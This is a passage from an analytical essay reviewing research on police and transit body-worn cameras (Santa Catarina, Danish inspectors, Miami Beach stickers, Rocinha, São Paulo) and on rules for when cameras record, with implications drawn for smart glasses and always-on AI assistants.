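People can also react to a camera by avoiding it. *Do body-worn cameras reduce eyewitness cooperation with the police?* (Hamm, D'Annunzio and colleagues, 2019) notes that legal scholars and journalists have long worried that cameras discourage witnesses from talking to the police. The Campbell review found no sign that people stopped calling for help. Calls to the police rose by 2.6% with cameras (interval −3.0% to +8.6%). But callers may still say less once an officer with a camera arrives, which call counts don't measure.

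### Fewer uses of force in Santa Catarina

The most encouraging police trial took place in the Brazilian state of Santa Catarina, where the homicide rate is about twice that of the United States. *Monitoring Technology* (Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial, in which 150 of 445 officers in five precincts were randomly chosen to wear cameras for 14 weeks in late 2018.

Officers there usually go out in pairs, so the researchers compared dispatches instead of officers. A dispatch, meaning one response to a call or incident, counted as a camera dispatch if at least one officer on it was in the camera group. With a third of the officers equipped, about 58% of dispatches had a camera. The staff who assigned the calls didn't know who had cameras, so they couldn't send those crews to quieter incidents. On two randomly chosen days in most weeks, nobody got a camera.

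The rules required officers to record nearly all dispatches that involved contact with the public, and to tell people about the recording whenever the situation allowed. Officers recorded only 24% of camera dispatches. Even allowing for the many dispatches that involve no contact, they probably recorded fewer than half of the encounters they should have.

Officers reported using force in 0.69% of dispatches without cameras and 0.26% of those with them, a fall of about 61%. Force was rare, so these rates represent roughly 40 incidents without cameras and 20 with them. Barbosa and colleagues also report a 47% fall in an index of "negative interactions", which combines force with two other measures. Those two contributed little to the fall. Handcuffing and arrests fell 6%, and charges of contempt, disobedience or resistance fell 28%, but neither change was statistically significant. The charges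 come closest to measuring how the public behaved, so the evidence that citizens became calmer is weak.

Barbosa and colleagues argue that cameras kept encounters from escalating. The police rated the risk of each call before sending anyone, based on signs such as weapons and serious injuries. In low-risk calls the index fell by 51% with cameras, while in high-risk calls it fell by 9%, which could easily be chance. On this account, a camera can stop an argument from turning into a fight but does little once the fight has started. The results fit that explanation, but the estimate for high-risk calls is imprecise, and the researchers inferred de-escalation from how encounters ended, without access to the footage.

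They also argue that the police changed more than the public did. Cameras had a clear effect only when a junior officer wore one. They reason that civilians usually can't tell officers' ranks apart, so a camera should be equally noticeable on a junior or a senior officer. The difference therefore probably comes from the police. A junior officer has a career to protect and may also be filming a superior.

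This is a clever use of the data, but it assumes the cameras were equally noticeable on junior and senior officers, and there is reason to doubt that. Barbosa and colleagues suggest that junior officers engage more actively with citizens, while senior officers tend to supervise. Junior officers also recorded more often, in 25% of dispatches compared with 19% for senior officers, and they were supposed to give a spoken warning when they recorded. People may therefore have seen and heard more about the camera when a junior officer wore it. The researchers accept that citizens may have changed their behavior too, and the trial can't really show how much officers and citizens each contributed.

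The cameras had a clearer effect on paperwork. They cut the share of dispatch reports that gave no information about the nature of the incident by 2.8 percentage points, from 47.3% without cameras. Reports of domestic violence rose by 69%, from about 1.6% of dispatches, an estimated 151 additional cases. Reports were also 20% more likely to include a victim, and officers were 9.5% more likely to refer a case to investigators. Officers probably wrote up cases they would otherwise have let go, since cameras are unlikely to have caused more domestic violence. A camera can therefore change what happens to recorded people later, whether or not they noticed it.

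On days without cameras, officers in the camera group used force about as often as their colleagues, but some of the improvement in their reports remained. They seem to have learned to write fuller reports, while their restraint depended on wearing the camera. That counts against Ariel's idea that officers learn to behave well on camera and keep doing so when it is off, at least over a period as short as 14 weeks.

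Barbosa and colleagues think their method explains why they found a large effect when other trials didn't. When they reanalyzed their own data by officer, the fall in force shrank from 61% to 26.5%, because many officers without cameras worked alongside someone who had one. Comparing days with and without cameras gave a fall of about 16%, which was not statistically significant. Spillover and coarse data can therefore hide an effect, but this doesn't show that they did so in the other trials. New York's precinct-level trial limited spillover and still found no fall in force. Differences between Brazilian and American policing probably matter too. Within Santa Catarina, the effect was much larger in neighborhoods where police had used force more often before the trial.

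### No effect for Danish ticket inspectors

After their pilot, the Danish researchers planned a full trial with about 60 inspectors and 3,000 shifts. Aalborg Universitet released the results in May 2026 in a fact sheet for participants, *Resultater fra undersøgelsen om kropskameraers forebyggende effekt*.

Fifty-five volunteers from three companies took part between August and December 2025. They learned by text message before each shift whether to wear a camera, and they wore one on half of their shifts. Afterwards they filled in a short questionnaire about how passengers had treated them, which produced 2,125 responses. The questionnaire covered behavior ranging from condescension and swearing to spitting and physical violence.

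Cameras made no difference to aggression, and inspectors felt no safer with them. The result was the same across areas, times of day and types of inspector. On certain shifts, some inspectors also wore a badge with a notice to passengers about the camera, and that made no difference either.

The trial improved on the railway study by counting everyday rudeness, which official records miss. Inspectors met some form of aggression on 20% of shifts. With about 1,000 shifts in each group, the trial would almost certainly have detected a fall to 10%, but could easily have missed a fall to 18%. Inspectors reported physical violence on only 1% of shifts, or about 20 in the whole trial, which is too few to show whether cameras prevent it. Aalborg Universitet concludes that cameras cannot prevent aggression and violence in inspectors' daily work, but the data support this only for aggression in general,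 not for violence. The Danish and British results may both be right, because the railway study mostly counted serious incidents, which were rare in the Danish trial.

The badge result is weaker than the main one. The largest company did not use badges, and the other two employed only about 40 eligible inspectors between them. The inspectors also knew when they were wearing a camera, which may have affected their answers, and they alternated between shifts with and without one. Still, if passengers had ignored the cameras only because they hadn't seen them, the badge should have helped, and there is no sign that it did.

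There may be a simpler reason why neither helped. *Ticket inspectors in action* analyzed footage of 123 fines on public buses, filmed by inspectors' own cameras, and found that aggressive encounters unfold as "character contests", in which neither side wants to lose face. A passenger arguing with an inspector may not be thinking about evidence, even if the badge is large.

Transport companies are buying cameras anyway. From December 2026, Deutsche Bahn's regional service in Germany is offering one to every train attendant who wants it, according to Berger's *Aktionsplan für mehr Sicherheit des Bahnpersonals wirkt*. The company hopes to reduce attacks. Companies can have other good reasons to buy cameras, such as documenting incidents for the police, but the Danish result should lower expectations that they will prevent attacks.

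### A warning sticker in Miami Beach

If cameras work by making people aware that they are being recorded, a more conspicuous camera should work better. In *Behind the yellow sticker*, Assaraf, Mouro and colleagues (2024) tested this with police in Miami Beach, Florida. For six months, randomly chosen units wore cameras with yellow stickers and the words "VIDEO & AUDIO", while the other units wore the same cameras without stickers. Neither group had to say anything about the camera, so the comparison isolated the visual warning.

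Officers with the stickers used force more often. Police1's *Body-worn cameras and the 'civilizing effect'*, written by an employee of a company that serves police departments, reports force in 0.22% of encounters with stickers and 0.14% without, a 57% increase, across about 28,400 encounters. (It also reports a 147% increase in the odds of force, which doesn't match those percentages and may come from a model that adjusts for other factors.) The increase was larger in encounters that officers started.

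These percentages imply only about 50 uses of force in the whole trial, too few for a simple comparison of the two rates to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. Assaraf and colleagues do report a significant difference, but that finding depends on their statistical model. The force figures also come from officers' own reports. The trial is decent evidence that stickers don't reduce force by much, and weaker evidence that they increase it.

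If the increase was real, people may have read the label as an accusation, or resented an officer who filmed them without explaining why. Officers may also have felt freer to use force with an obvious camera to back them up. We can't tell from the force rates alone whether the public's reactions or the officers' caused the increase.

*Body-worn camera footage analysis of use-of-force encounters* (Assaraf, Mouro and colleagues, 2026) followed up by examining the footage of all 48 recorded encounters in which officers used force. Procedural justice is the idea that people cooperate more with authorities who treat them fairly, and the study looked for four elements of it: neutrality, respect, trustworthy motives and giving people a chance to speak. Officers applied procedural justice in about 53% of the cases, with no significant difference between the groups. But officers with stickers had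 more opportunities to apply it and did not take them.

Assaraf and colleagues think these missed opportunities help explain the higher rate of force, but that is hard to establish from 48 encounters that all ended in force. Testing this would require comparing them with encounters that ended peacefully, where officers may have missed just as many opportunities.

Both Assaraf's team and Ariel (who worked on the trial) suspect that people needed an explanation. Police use of force fell in Santa Catarina, where the rules called for a spoken warning, and rose in Miami Beach, where officers showed a sign and said nothing. The two places differ in too many ways for this to settle anything, but it fits the idea that telling people why the camera is there matters more than making it easier to see.

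A spoken warning about recording can also be a threat, particularly when it comes in the middle of an argument rather than at the start of a conversation. *Exploring the use of body worn cameras in acute mental health wards* describes a pilot in which staff on two wards reported using their cameras 50 times over 543 shift reports. In 19 of those cases they warned the patient but never pressed record, so they evidently saw the warning as useful in itself.

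### Recording lights on smart glasses

Makers of camera glasses rely mainly on lights to tell people they are being recorded. Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which have sold more than two million units, show a small LED while they record, and Snap's Spectacles use a ring of LEDs. Glasses need a signal more than phones do because someone filming with a phone usually has to hold it up, while someone wearing glasses can start recording with a word or a light touch.

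Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, doubt that these lights work. They write that people can't see the LED in bright surroundings or from a distance, that it is easily blocked, and that it means nothing to someone who doesn't know the product. They took these points from earlier research and did not test them. Some of that research is interviews with wearers, which can reveal awkward moments but can't show how often people notice the light, because a wearer who says nobody minded may have been among people who never saw it.

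To measure how often people notice the light, researchers need to show it to them at known distances and in different lighting, without telling them what to look for, and then count how many saw it and how many knew what it meant. The police and transport studies are only a rough substitute for this test. Most passengers in the Danish pilot missed a camera on an inspector's uniform, and an LED is much smaller. But people look at each other's faces more than at their chests, so they might notice a light beside the eyes more often than its size suggests.

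Wang and colleagues did measure what people want, in a survey of 525 people in China. Of these, 232 used smart glasses or might do so, and 293 answered as bystanders. The questions covered six situations, from public places to private ones, among strangers and acquaintances. Bystanders wanted more control over the sharing of their data, and wanted to be asked first more often, than wearers were willing to accept. In sensitive settings, 65% to 90% of bystanders said they would act to protect themselves.

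These statements are about imagined situations, and people may do much less when a real acquaintance is wearing the glasses. The Danish badge was a plain notice to passengers that a camera might record them, and their behavior didn't measurably change. But people may react differently in a fitting room than on a train, and the Danish study measured aggression, so it would have missed a passenger who quietly turned away.

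Wang and colleagues also interviewed 20 people, some of them researchers and some experienced users, about 12 technologies for protecting bystanders. Every approach had a cost:

- Stronger signals, such as sounds or alerts on nearby phones, are harder to miss but interrupt the conversation they are meant to protect.
- Some systems let bystanders refuse, for example with a gesture or a marker on their clothes. These put the work on the bystander, who has to prepare for glasses they may never meet, and they fail if a manufacturer ignores the marker.
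- Glasses can blur bystanders' faces automatically. The bystander can't see this happening, so it protects them without reassuring them.

No signal will satisfy people who object to the recording itself. In *Danskerne og kropskameraer* (2024), a survey of Danes, about nine in ten would let the police use body cameras to document their dealings with others, but only 13% would let private citizens do so. Many people seem to accept police cameras because of the police's role, and a recording light doesn't give a private wearer the same justification.

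### How much can a light do?

A recording light protects people only if they see it, know what it means and feel able to object, and the wearer then responds. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the people nearby saw the light, half of those understood it and half of those felt able to object. Only one in eight would say anything. An employee talking to a manager, or a guest at a friend's dinner, could easily feel unable to object even if they saw the light and understood it.

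The second step, understanding what the LED means, may get easier as people encounter more smart glasses. Gao and colleagues cite a forecast that annual shipments of smart glasses without displays will roughly double between 2026 and 2030. But people may also start to ignore the LED, as they do security cameras in shops.

Recording lights are even less useful on always-on assistants. A light is informative because it is usually off. If an assistant takes in sound or images all day, an accurate light stays on all day, and bystanders can't tell from it that a particular remark is going into a searchable memory. They also can't tell whether glasses are translating a menu or looking up the face of the person across the table. An unlit light isn't fully reassuring either, since earlier studies found that bystanders tend to assume camera glasses are always recording.

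A light is still worth having because it costs little and gives an attentive person some chance to ask a question or leave. But the evidence doesn't support treating it as a substitute for asking bystanders, or reading their silence as agreement. The results from the badges in Denmark and the stickers in Miami Beach also give little reason to expect a brighter light to make anyone behave better.

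Telling people at the start of a conversation that they are being recorded, and what the assistant keeps, seems more promising. They then notice the recording and understand most of what it involves. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from police work, mostly from trials that changed several things at once. Wearers may also find it hard to keep doing this. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which wearers were generally willing to signal that they were recording but worried about social friction, and an announcement causes much more friction than an LED.

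## Who decides when the camera records

Jefferys and colleagues point out that few studies of body cameras check how closely officers follow the recording rules. Recording rates can be low. *To activate, or not to activate* (Oglesby-Neal, Peterson and Lawrence, 2024) examined about 1.07 million cases of an officer attending an event in Milwaukee. Officers recorded 41.5% of calls from the public and 44.1% of the activities they started themselves. Some of those events presumably involved no contact with anyone, so the rate for real encounters was probably higher.

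Officers in the same department can also differ a great deal in how often they record. *Activation of Body-Worn Cameras* covers 40 officers in Anaheim, California, during their first six months with cameras in 2015. Their average recording rates ranged from 0% to 72%.

An officer who can choose what to record may leave out the encounters where video matters most. Departments can respond by tightening the activation rule, enforcing it, or removing the officer's control over when the camera records.

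### How a recording starts

Usually the officer decides when to record by pressing a button. This keeps meal breaks and private conversations off the record, but recording then depends on the officer remembering and wanting to press it, and on how firmly the department words its rule. In New South Wales, Australia, police instructions list situations in which officers "should" record, then tell them to use their own judgment. The Law Enforcement Conduct Commission's *Review of NSW Police Force body-worn video policy and practice* (2025) counted 124 allegations in a year that officers had broken the camera instructions. The police declined to investigate 57 and found misconduct in 34.

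In one case the commission reviewed, a young person jumped from a stolen car and accused the officers who tackled him of punching him in the face. The officers were wearing cameras but hadn't switched them on. The police decided that the officers had complied with the instructions, since they were in uniform and wearing the cameras, and that it was reasonable to overlook the button in a fast-moving chase. The commission wants recording to be mandatory whenever officers use their legal powers.

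A sensor can start the recording instead. New South Wales is buying cameras that switch on by Bluetooth when an officer draws a handgun or Taser. Police Chief Magazine's *The Evolution of Body-Worn Camera Technology Brings Policy-Based Automatic Recording*, which reads rather like an advertisement, describes a system that also recovers the two minutes before the draw. With a sensor, recording doesn't depend on the officer remembering to start it, but the sensor responds only to what it can detect. As the commission notes, most police work never involves drawing a weapon. An officer could shove someone or search them unlawfully without triggering the camera.

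The pre-event buffer only partly makes up for late starts. Illinois law (*50 ILCS 706/10-20*) requires cameras to keep at least the 30 seconds before activation. But if an officer stops recording and restarts 15 seconds later, the buffer holds only those 15 seconds, according to the New York Police Department's 2026 camera policy.

*Hands Off* (Moreno, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, compared departments that adopted a holster sensor at different times. Use of force fell by 36% to 44% with the sensor, while ordinary cameras had no significant effect. Arrests didn't change, which suggests that officers hadn't simply stopped working.

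These effects are large for a sensor that reacts only to a drawn gun. Departments with the sensor also uploaded 52% to 95% more videos per encounter, and officers draw guns far too rarely for the sensor alone to explain that increase. The departments probably made other changes around the same time, such as enforcing their rules more strictly or using other triggers. The thesis is decent evidence that departments that take recording seriously use less force, but weaker evidence that the holster sensor causes the reduction.

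A dispatcher or supervisor could also start the camera remotely. This takes the decision away from the officer whose conduct is in question, but the remote operator works for the same department and has to know that something is happening. There is little evidence on how well remote activation works.

The last option is continuous recording, which removes the decision to start. São Paulo's police adopted it on a large scale. Continuous recording needs far more storage, and New South Wales police cited a lack of storage as a main reason they didn't make recording mandatory, even under their current system. Officers can also defeat continuous recording by never turning the camera on.

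### Ten trials sorted by compliance

Much of the case against letting officers choose rests on one analysis. *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) reanalyzed ten trials in eight police departments, covering 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts. The trials randomly assigned which shifts had cameras. On average across the trials, cameras had no effect on officers' use of force, but the results varied between sites more than chance would easily explain.

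The trial protocol gave officers almost no choice about when to record. On camera shifts, they had to start recording as soon as they left the car to deal with anyone, and tell people they were recording. They could stop once the situation was stable or the suspect was in custody. A few types of case were exempt. On other shifts, they weren't supposed to carry a camera.

Many departments didn't follow this. Some told the researchers that officers were deciding for themselves when to record. The researchers also checked the camera data. They counted it as a violation if a shift without cameras produced a minute or more of footage, or if a shift with cameras produced none. They then sorted the sites into three groups.

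| What officers did | Sites | Officers | Force on camera shifts, compared with other shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the protocol on both kinds of shift | 3 | 160 | 37% lower |
| Chose when to record on camera shifts, but left cameras off on the others | 3 | 315 | 71% higher |
| Broke the protocol on both kinds of shift | 4 | 1,647 | No detectable difference |

(The paper's abstract puts four sites in the middle group, which would make eleven trials. The text and the list of sites both give three.)

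The bottom row is unsurprising, because if officers record whenever they like on both kinds of shift, the trial compares two versions of the same thing. The argument about discretion depends on the striking contrast between the first two rows. The researchers had planned in advance to compare sites by compliance, so they didn't pick that split because it gave an exciting result.

Within each site, cameras were assigned to shifts at random, so the 71% is a reasonable estimate of what cameras did at those three sites. But departments were not assigned at random to follow the protocol or leave officers discretion. A department that can get its officers to follow a demanding rule about cameras may also train and supervise them better, and its officers may respond to cameras differently for that reason.

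The groups are also very small. Even if all three compliant sites had lower results than the other three, chance alone would produce that pattern one time in 20, because six sites can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways. The three compliant sites are probably only two places. Two of them, with 45 officers between them, have the same population, number of shifts and officer-hours, and the paper's population total counts that population once.

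"Compliance" is a loose label too. An officer who recorded one encounter out of ten on a camera shift would count as compliant in the camera data, because the shift produced some footage. We know the compliant sites used their cameras, but not whether they recorded every encounter.

Ariel and colleagues offer two speculations about why discretion would increase the use of force. The first is that officers switch the camera on when an encounter is already turning aggressive. This would make recorded encounters look more violent than unrecorded ones, but the trials compared whole shifts, and filming the worst encounters doesn't add violence to a shift. The second is that switching on a camera during a tense encounter provokes people. That could raise the total, and it fits the idea that a late warning comes across as a threat.

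A change in which arrests officers made could also explain the increase in force at the discretion sites. The researchers measured force per arrest, and an earlier trial in Mesa, Arizona, found that officers with cameras made fewer arrests. If officers at the discretion sites stopped making minor arrests but still made the difficult ones, force per arrest would rise without anyone becoming more violent. Extra reporting of filmed incidents could also raise the figures, though it should then have raised them at the compliant sites too.

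Other trials don't consistently support the discretion theory. Washington's officers recorded most of what they should have, but force didn't fall. In Santa Catarina, force fell sharply even though officers often ignored the recording rule. The Campbell review was appropriately cautious. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary, restricting officers' discretion "may reduce" use of force. Cameras quite plausibly reduce force less when officers control them, but I would be surprised if discretion generally raised force by anything like 71%.

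### Rocinha

A trial in Rocinha, a favela (informal settlement) of about 120,000 people in Rio de Janeiro, shows what can happen when officers reject the cameras altogether. In a survey of 1,873 residents just before the trial, 61% said they feared being killed by the police.

*Warriors and Vigilantes as Police Officers* (Magaloni, Melo and Robles, 2023) tracked 857 officers over about 52,000 individual shifts between December 2015 and November 2016. The researchers assigned cameras to patrol units by shift, mostly at random, although some units had cameras throughout. At first, some units had to record continuously and others only when dealing with the public. The researchers expected the continuous rule to be harder to evade, but they dropped it in July 2016 because officers strongly disliked it and consistently ignored it.

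Early on, officers switched on about 40% of the cameras at least once per shift. By August the figure was under 5%, and it later rose to around 10%. The rules required officers to record the incidents they registered, but they failed to record about half of them.

In May the police command ordered officers to record every incident they reported, and set out a procedure for penalizing those who refused. Recording increased, then collapsed again because local supervisors didn't report anyone. In the researchers' surveys, 80% of officers knew they could be punished for not using the cameras, but only 9% had received a warning. Hardly anyone watched the videos. Later it helped a little when the researchers gave officers printed reports of their own camera use and superiors questioned some of those who recorded least.

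Cameras seemed to change what officers did even when switched off. Units with cameras registered 46% fewer incidents overall. They registered 39% fewer stop-and-searches and other encounters that officers started, 43% fewer responses to calls from the operations center, and 60% fewer responses to requests in the street. The last figure is very uncertain because the trial included only 81 such requests, and any reduction from 10% to 80% would fit the data.

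Magaloni and colleagues think officers avoided the public so they wouldn't have to record. One commander had predicted that cameras would "stop them from doing their job". Residents may have been relieved that officers made fewer searches, but officers also answered fewer calls for help, which residents presumably didn't welcome.

Some of this drop may only reflect incidents that officers didn't report. The researchers counted incidents that officers registered, and they acknowledge that officers probably left many out. An officer who had to film every reported incident could avoid the camera by not reporting, which would lower the count just as doing less police work would.

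The paper also reports that the drop disappeared on shifts when officers did record. I don't put much weight on this, because an officer needs an incident to record, so shifts with recordings will tend to have more incidents whatever effect cameras have.

Rocinha had two supervisors, and between February and July the researchers gave them cameras in randomly chosen weeks. When the supervisors had cameras, the chance that a unit registered an incident on a given shift rose from about 1% to 4%. Magaloni and colleagues suggest that supervisors who were on camera themselves felt they had to supervise properly. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only two supervisors and a few months of data. But the result fits what happened to the May order, which also seems to have depended on whether the officers' immediate bosses cared.

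In Rocinha, officers who said they had wounded someone with a firearm recorded less, and those who reported more hostility from residents recorded more. This is worrying because it suggests that some officers used the camera to protect themselves while those most in need of scrutiny left it off. But the analysis used only about 250 survey responses, and White, Malm and Katz (2024) found elsewhere that officers' characteristics and performance were not the main drivers of recording. Rocinha is an extreme case, and most departments probably have a bigger problem with habit and forgetfulness than with violent officers hiding evidence.

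### A high recording rate can hide the gap

Suppose a department has 1,000 encounters in a month, and people later dispute what happened in 20 of them. Officers record 90% of the undisputed encounters and half of the disputed ones.

- Ordinary encounters recorded: 90% of 980 = 882
- Disputed encounters recorded: 50% of 20 = 10
- Overall recording rate: 892 of 1,000, or 89%

The department can truthfully report 89% compliance even though it has no video of ten disputed encounters, half of the total. If officers recorded every ordinary encounter, compliance would rise to 99% with the same ten videos missing. Disputed encounters are so few that the overall rate is almost no help in judging how many of them were recorded.

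Real audits report similar totals. *Atlanta Police Department Body-Worn Cameras Follow-Up* (2025), from the Atlanta City Auditor's Office, found video for 88% of dispatched calls, up from 33% in the office's 2018 audit. In one Philadelphia district, the Citizens Police Oversight Commission (2025) found footage for 64 of 73 vehicle stops that should have had it, also 88%. Both rates are respectable, but they can't show whether the other 12% is missing at random.

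Some of the evidence is reassuring. In Milwaukee, officers recorded more often when a call involved a crime against a person, or when the encounter ended in a citation or an arrest. Cronkite News' *Phoenix police show violent encounters between officers and civilians in edited videos* (2025) reports that an officer failed to record in one of every 25 encounters in which Phoenix police injured or killed someone. That is too many, but far fewer than the half in the hypothetical. Officers seem to record most of the events they know someone will review. The larger risk is probably an encounter that ends without an arrest or a report and leads to a complaint a week later.

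A video can miss important parts of an encounter if the officer starts the camera late or stops it early. Atlanta's auditors found that officers had started and stopped the camera properly in 79% of sampled videos. The NYC Comptroller's *NYPD Does Not Comply with FOIL Obligations for Body Worn Camera Footage* (2025) reports that officers started late or stopped early in 18% of 7,797 videos. It also reports that the department couldn't find footage for 36% of the emergency dispatches auditors checked.

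New York's internal checks are badly suited to finding gaps in footage. Each month, sergeants are supposed to review five randomly chosen videos from their officers. This can catch a recording that started late, but it can't reveal an incident that was never recorded. A better check would start from the complaints and use-of-force reports and count how many have complete footage.

### Laws that count missing video against the police

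Some American states attach legal consequences to missing footage, and Colorado's law is among the toughest. Under *C.R.S. Section 24-31-902*, as published by Public.Law, if an officer fails to record when required, an investigator, judge or jury may infer that the missing footage would have shown misconduct by the officer. This "adverse inference" doesn't apply in a criminal case against the officer. Courts must also presume that unrecorded statements are inadmissible when the prosecution wants to introduce them through that officer, but the prosecution can rebut this presumption.

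In *People v. Havens* (2025), a Colorado police officer had muted his camera's sound because colleagues were chatting about personal matters. He forgot to turn it back on before asking a motel clerk which room a suspect was staying in. The clerk's answer was the only basis for searching that room, where police found drugs. The trial judge barred the officer from testifying about the clerk's statement or why the sound was off, and threw out the evidence. The Colorado Supreme Court reversed, because a presumption that the prosecution can rebut is meaningless if the prosecution never gets the chance to rebut it. The court sent the case back for a hearing without saying who should win.

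Another Colorado case, reported in The Gazette's *Finger pushing* (2025), involved a man charged with a felony for fleeing the police in a car. An officer had correctly recorded a search of the car but then labeled the video a "non-event", which scheduled it for deletion after 30 days. The police had the car towed, and the government later sold it. The defense argued that the video might have shown who had been driving. The trial judge agreed to tell jurors that they could infer misconduct, which prosecutors called a "massive blow" to their case. A further penalty the judge imposed was later overturned.

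Illinois law is more lenient. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *50 ILCS 706/10-30*, if a court finds it more likely than not that someone intentionally failed to capture a recording, or destroyed or altered it, the judge or jury must consider that when weighing the evidence, unless the state gives a reasonable justification. In the Illinois State Bar Association's *People v. Tompkins*, the state's Supreme Court upheld a conviction although the trial judge had refused to instruct the jury about an unrecorded encounter. The defendant's proposed instruction had omitted the question of justification.

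New Jersey's law creates a "rebuttable presumption that exculpatory evidence", meaning evidence that would help clear the defendant, "was destroyed or not captured". In a ruling reproduced in *Failure to activate body worn cameras* (2026), a court declined to throw out the police's other evidence, noting that the legislature had not told judges to do so. In a separate case from the New Jersey Courts, a trial judge held that the presumption applies only at trial, so a defendant couldn't use it earlier to challenge a search.

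The logic behind all three laws is sound. Without them, an officer who expects a video to look bad is better off with no video. If a court can assume that a missing video would have looked bad, the officer gains less from not having one. But the penalty mostly hurts the prosecution's case, which an officer may not care much about. The laws also do little for someone the police mistreated but never charged, unless that person files a complaint or sues.

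The rules differ mainly in how they treat honest mistakes. The Colorado State Patrol warns troopers that the presumption against their evidence applies regardless of intent. This will sometimes penalize an officer who forgot, as the one at the motel said he had. The Illinois rule avoids that, but it is difficult to prove that an officer left a camera off on purpose when he can always say he forgot. For police, Colorado's approach seems better to me, because recording is part of an officer's job and the prosecution still gets to explain.

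### Who holds the switch on an assistant

Researchers haven't tested how control over recording affects the owners of AI assistants, so we can only infer an answer from police cameras. It's also less clear who controls recording on an AI assistant than on a police camera.

The owner of a personal AI device has the most obvious control over it, such as the button on a Bee. If the device listens by default, the owner decides when it stops rather than when it starts. An officer who forgets to turn on a body camera loses evidence, but an owner who forgets to turn off a listening device captures people who might have objected.

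The maker of an always-on assistant decides what the button does, whether the device listens by default, and whether it keeps the audio or only a summary. The maker may be able to change these settings with a software update. An employer that issues the assistant can set the rule for when to activate it. The software also selects which parts of a conversation go into a summary.

The concern about police discretion is that officers control the evidence about their own conduct. This concern carries over well to assistant owners who hold power over the other person, such as a manager disciplining an employee or a paid carer looking after a patient. Either could mute the device before behaving badly.

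The argument for taking away the wearer's control over when the camera records carries over poorly when the wearer is the weaker party. Suppose an employee records a manager who has been bullying them. The recording is meant to check the manager's conduct, so taking away the employee's control wouldn't restrain anyone. With that control, however, the employee could make the evidence unfair by recording the manager's outburst and leaving out what came before it. The ten trials measured police use of force, so they don't show how large this problem is.

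Ariel and colleagues concluded that police cameras should stay on for the whole shift, but that remedy carries over even less well to personal AI. An assistant that its owner couldn't switch off would record every friend, child and doctor the owner talked to, with no public purpose to justify it. For private owners, I think an easy off switch matters more than a complete record. Mandatory recording makes more sense where an employer issues the device to staff with power over vulnerable people. Even then, the evidence from Rocinha suggests that the rule will fail if supervisors don't believe in it.

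An easier improvement would be for the assistant's log to record when the owner mutes the device, so that anyone reading it later would at least know that something was missing. The owner could still hide a gap by deleting entries afterwards, unless the log recorded deletions too.

Courts or employers might then hold a gap against the owner, since suspicion is natural when an assistant that records all day was off during the one conversation in dispute. Colorado's rule would be a poor model here, because a private owner has no duty to record and could be penalized for muting the device at a friend's request. The Illinois approach fits better, since it depends on whether the gap was deliberate and whether there was a good reason for it.

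Accidental gaps may be more common than deliberate ones. People in an argument talk over each other, which probably makes their words harder to transcribe than calm conversation. An assistant could capture 90% of ordinary remarks but only half of heated ones, and its maker could still truthfully advertise 89% accuracy. The owner would not know which heated remarks were missing. Makers could check for this problem by testing their software on arguments separately, instead of reporting one average for all speech.

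## Continuous recording by the São Paulo police

São Paulo's police are among the few forces to have recorded whole shifts on a large scale, so their program is the closest police equivalent to an always-on assistant. Killings by officers fell sharply after the cameras arrived, then rose most of the way back to their earlier level while officers were still wearing the same cameras.

### The program

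Despite its name, the Military Police of São Paulo state is the ordinary patrol force, which answers emergency calls and makes arrests. With about 80,000 officers, it is the largest police force in Latin America. Police in the state killed 867 people in 2019, about six times the US rate per capita, according to *Body-Worn Cameras and Racial Disparities in Police Violence* (Fagundes, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025).

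The force began studying body cameras in 2014. Legal action by state prosecutors later sped up the project, according to NEV-USP and FBSP (2024), two Brazilian research groups that study violence and policing. The program, Olho Vivo, started in 2020, and the main rollout began in June 2021. It eventually reached 10,125 cameras.

The cameras recorded video for an officer's whole shift. However, Brazil's Supreme Court (STF) notes in its December 9, 2024 order in *Suspensão de Liminar 1.696* that they captured audio only after the officer started it by hand. If the officer didn't, the video was silent, and nobody could check later what the officer had said.

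Supervisors already oversaw patrols in the field. The program required them to review their subordinates' footage regularly and encouraged them to comment on both mistakes and good work. Fagundes and colleagues don't report how often supervisors did this. Their evaluation therefore can't separate the effect of the cameras from the effect of the duty to review footage.

### Comparing areas that got cameras at different times

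São Paulo didn't assign cameras at random. It equipped all the street officers in an area at once and reached different areas on different dates. Fagundes and colleagues used those dates for a difference-in-differences comparison, like Kim's study of American departments, in four steps:

1. They counted the people killed by police in each of 179 precincts in the São Paulo metropolitan area, in two-month periods from April 2020 to August 2022.
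2. They sorted the precincts by when cameras arrived: June 2021, February 2022, April 2022 or August 2022. The study ends as the last group gets its cameras, so that group serves as the comparison throughout.
3. For each earlier group, they compared the change in killings after cameras arrived with the change over the same months in the comparison group.
4. They averaged the results.

The basic equation, slightly simplified, is

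killings = β × cameras + precinct + period + error

The variable "cameras" is 1 if a precinct had them in that period and 0 if it didn't. The precinct term accounts for lasting differences between precincts, since a violent precinct tends to stay violent. The period term accounts for anything that affected the whole area at once, such as a lockdown. β is the change in killings associated with cameras after accounting for both.

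When cameras arrive in waves, estimating this equation directly partly compares precincts that are getting cameras with precincts that already have them. This is known to distort the estimate if the cameras' effect grows or fades over time. The researchers' preferred method avoids the problem by comparing each wave only with the precincts that got cameras last.

At baseline, police killed 0.386 people per precinct every two months, or about one every five months. Cameras reduced this rate by 0.200 (51.8%), to about one death every eleven months. Killings of Black people fell by 71.8%. The estimated fall for White people was much smaller and could easily be due to chance.

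Officers don't seem to have achieved this by doing less. They registered 12.6% more incidents when they had cameras, and arrests stayed about the same. In Rocinha, by contrast, units with cameras registered 46% fewer incidents. In São Paulo, domestic violence reports in the Military Police's records roughly doubled, rising by about nine cases per precinct every two months. The records of the Civilian Police, the separate force that investigates crimes, showed an increase of about seven cases, which was only 5% because the starting number was much higher.

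As in Santa Catarina, officers may have written up more of what they already did. The arrest figures are more reassuring, because they make a fall of more than about 10% unlikely.

Fagundes and colleagues also found no clear change in recorded resistance or contempt toward officers, and concluded that the police changed their behavior more than the public did. That is plausible, but the simpler method shows a 25.5% fall in resistance cases, so calmer encounters may have played some part.

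### How solid is the 52%?

The method assumes that killings would have followed the same trend in both sets of precincts if nobody had received cameras. Even if that is right, the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.099, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2% to no police killings at all. The simpler method gives a fall of 41%, with an interval from about 17% to 65%.

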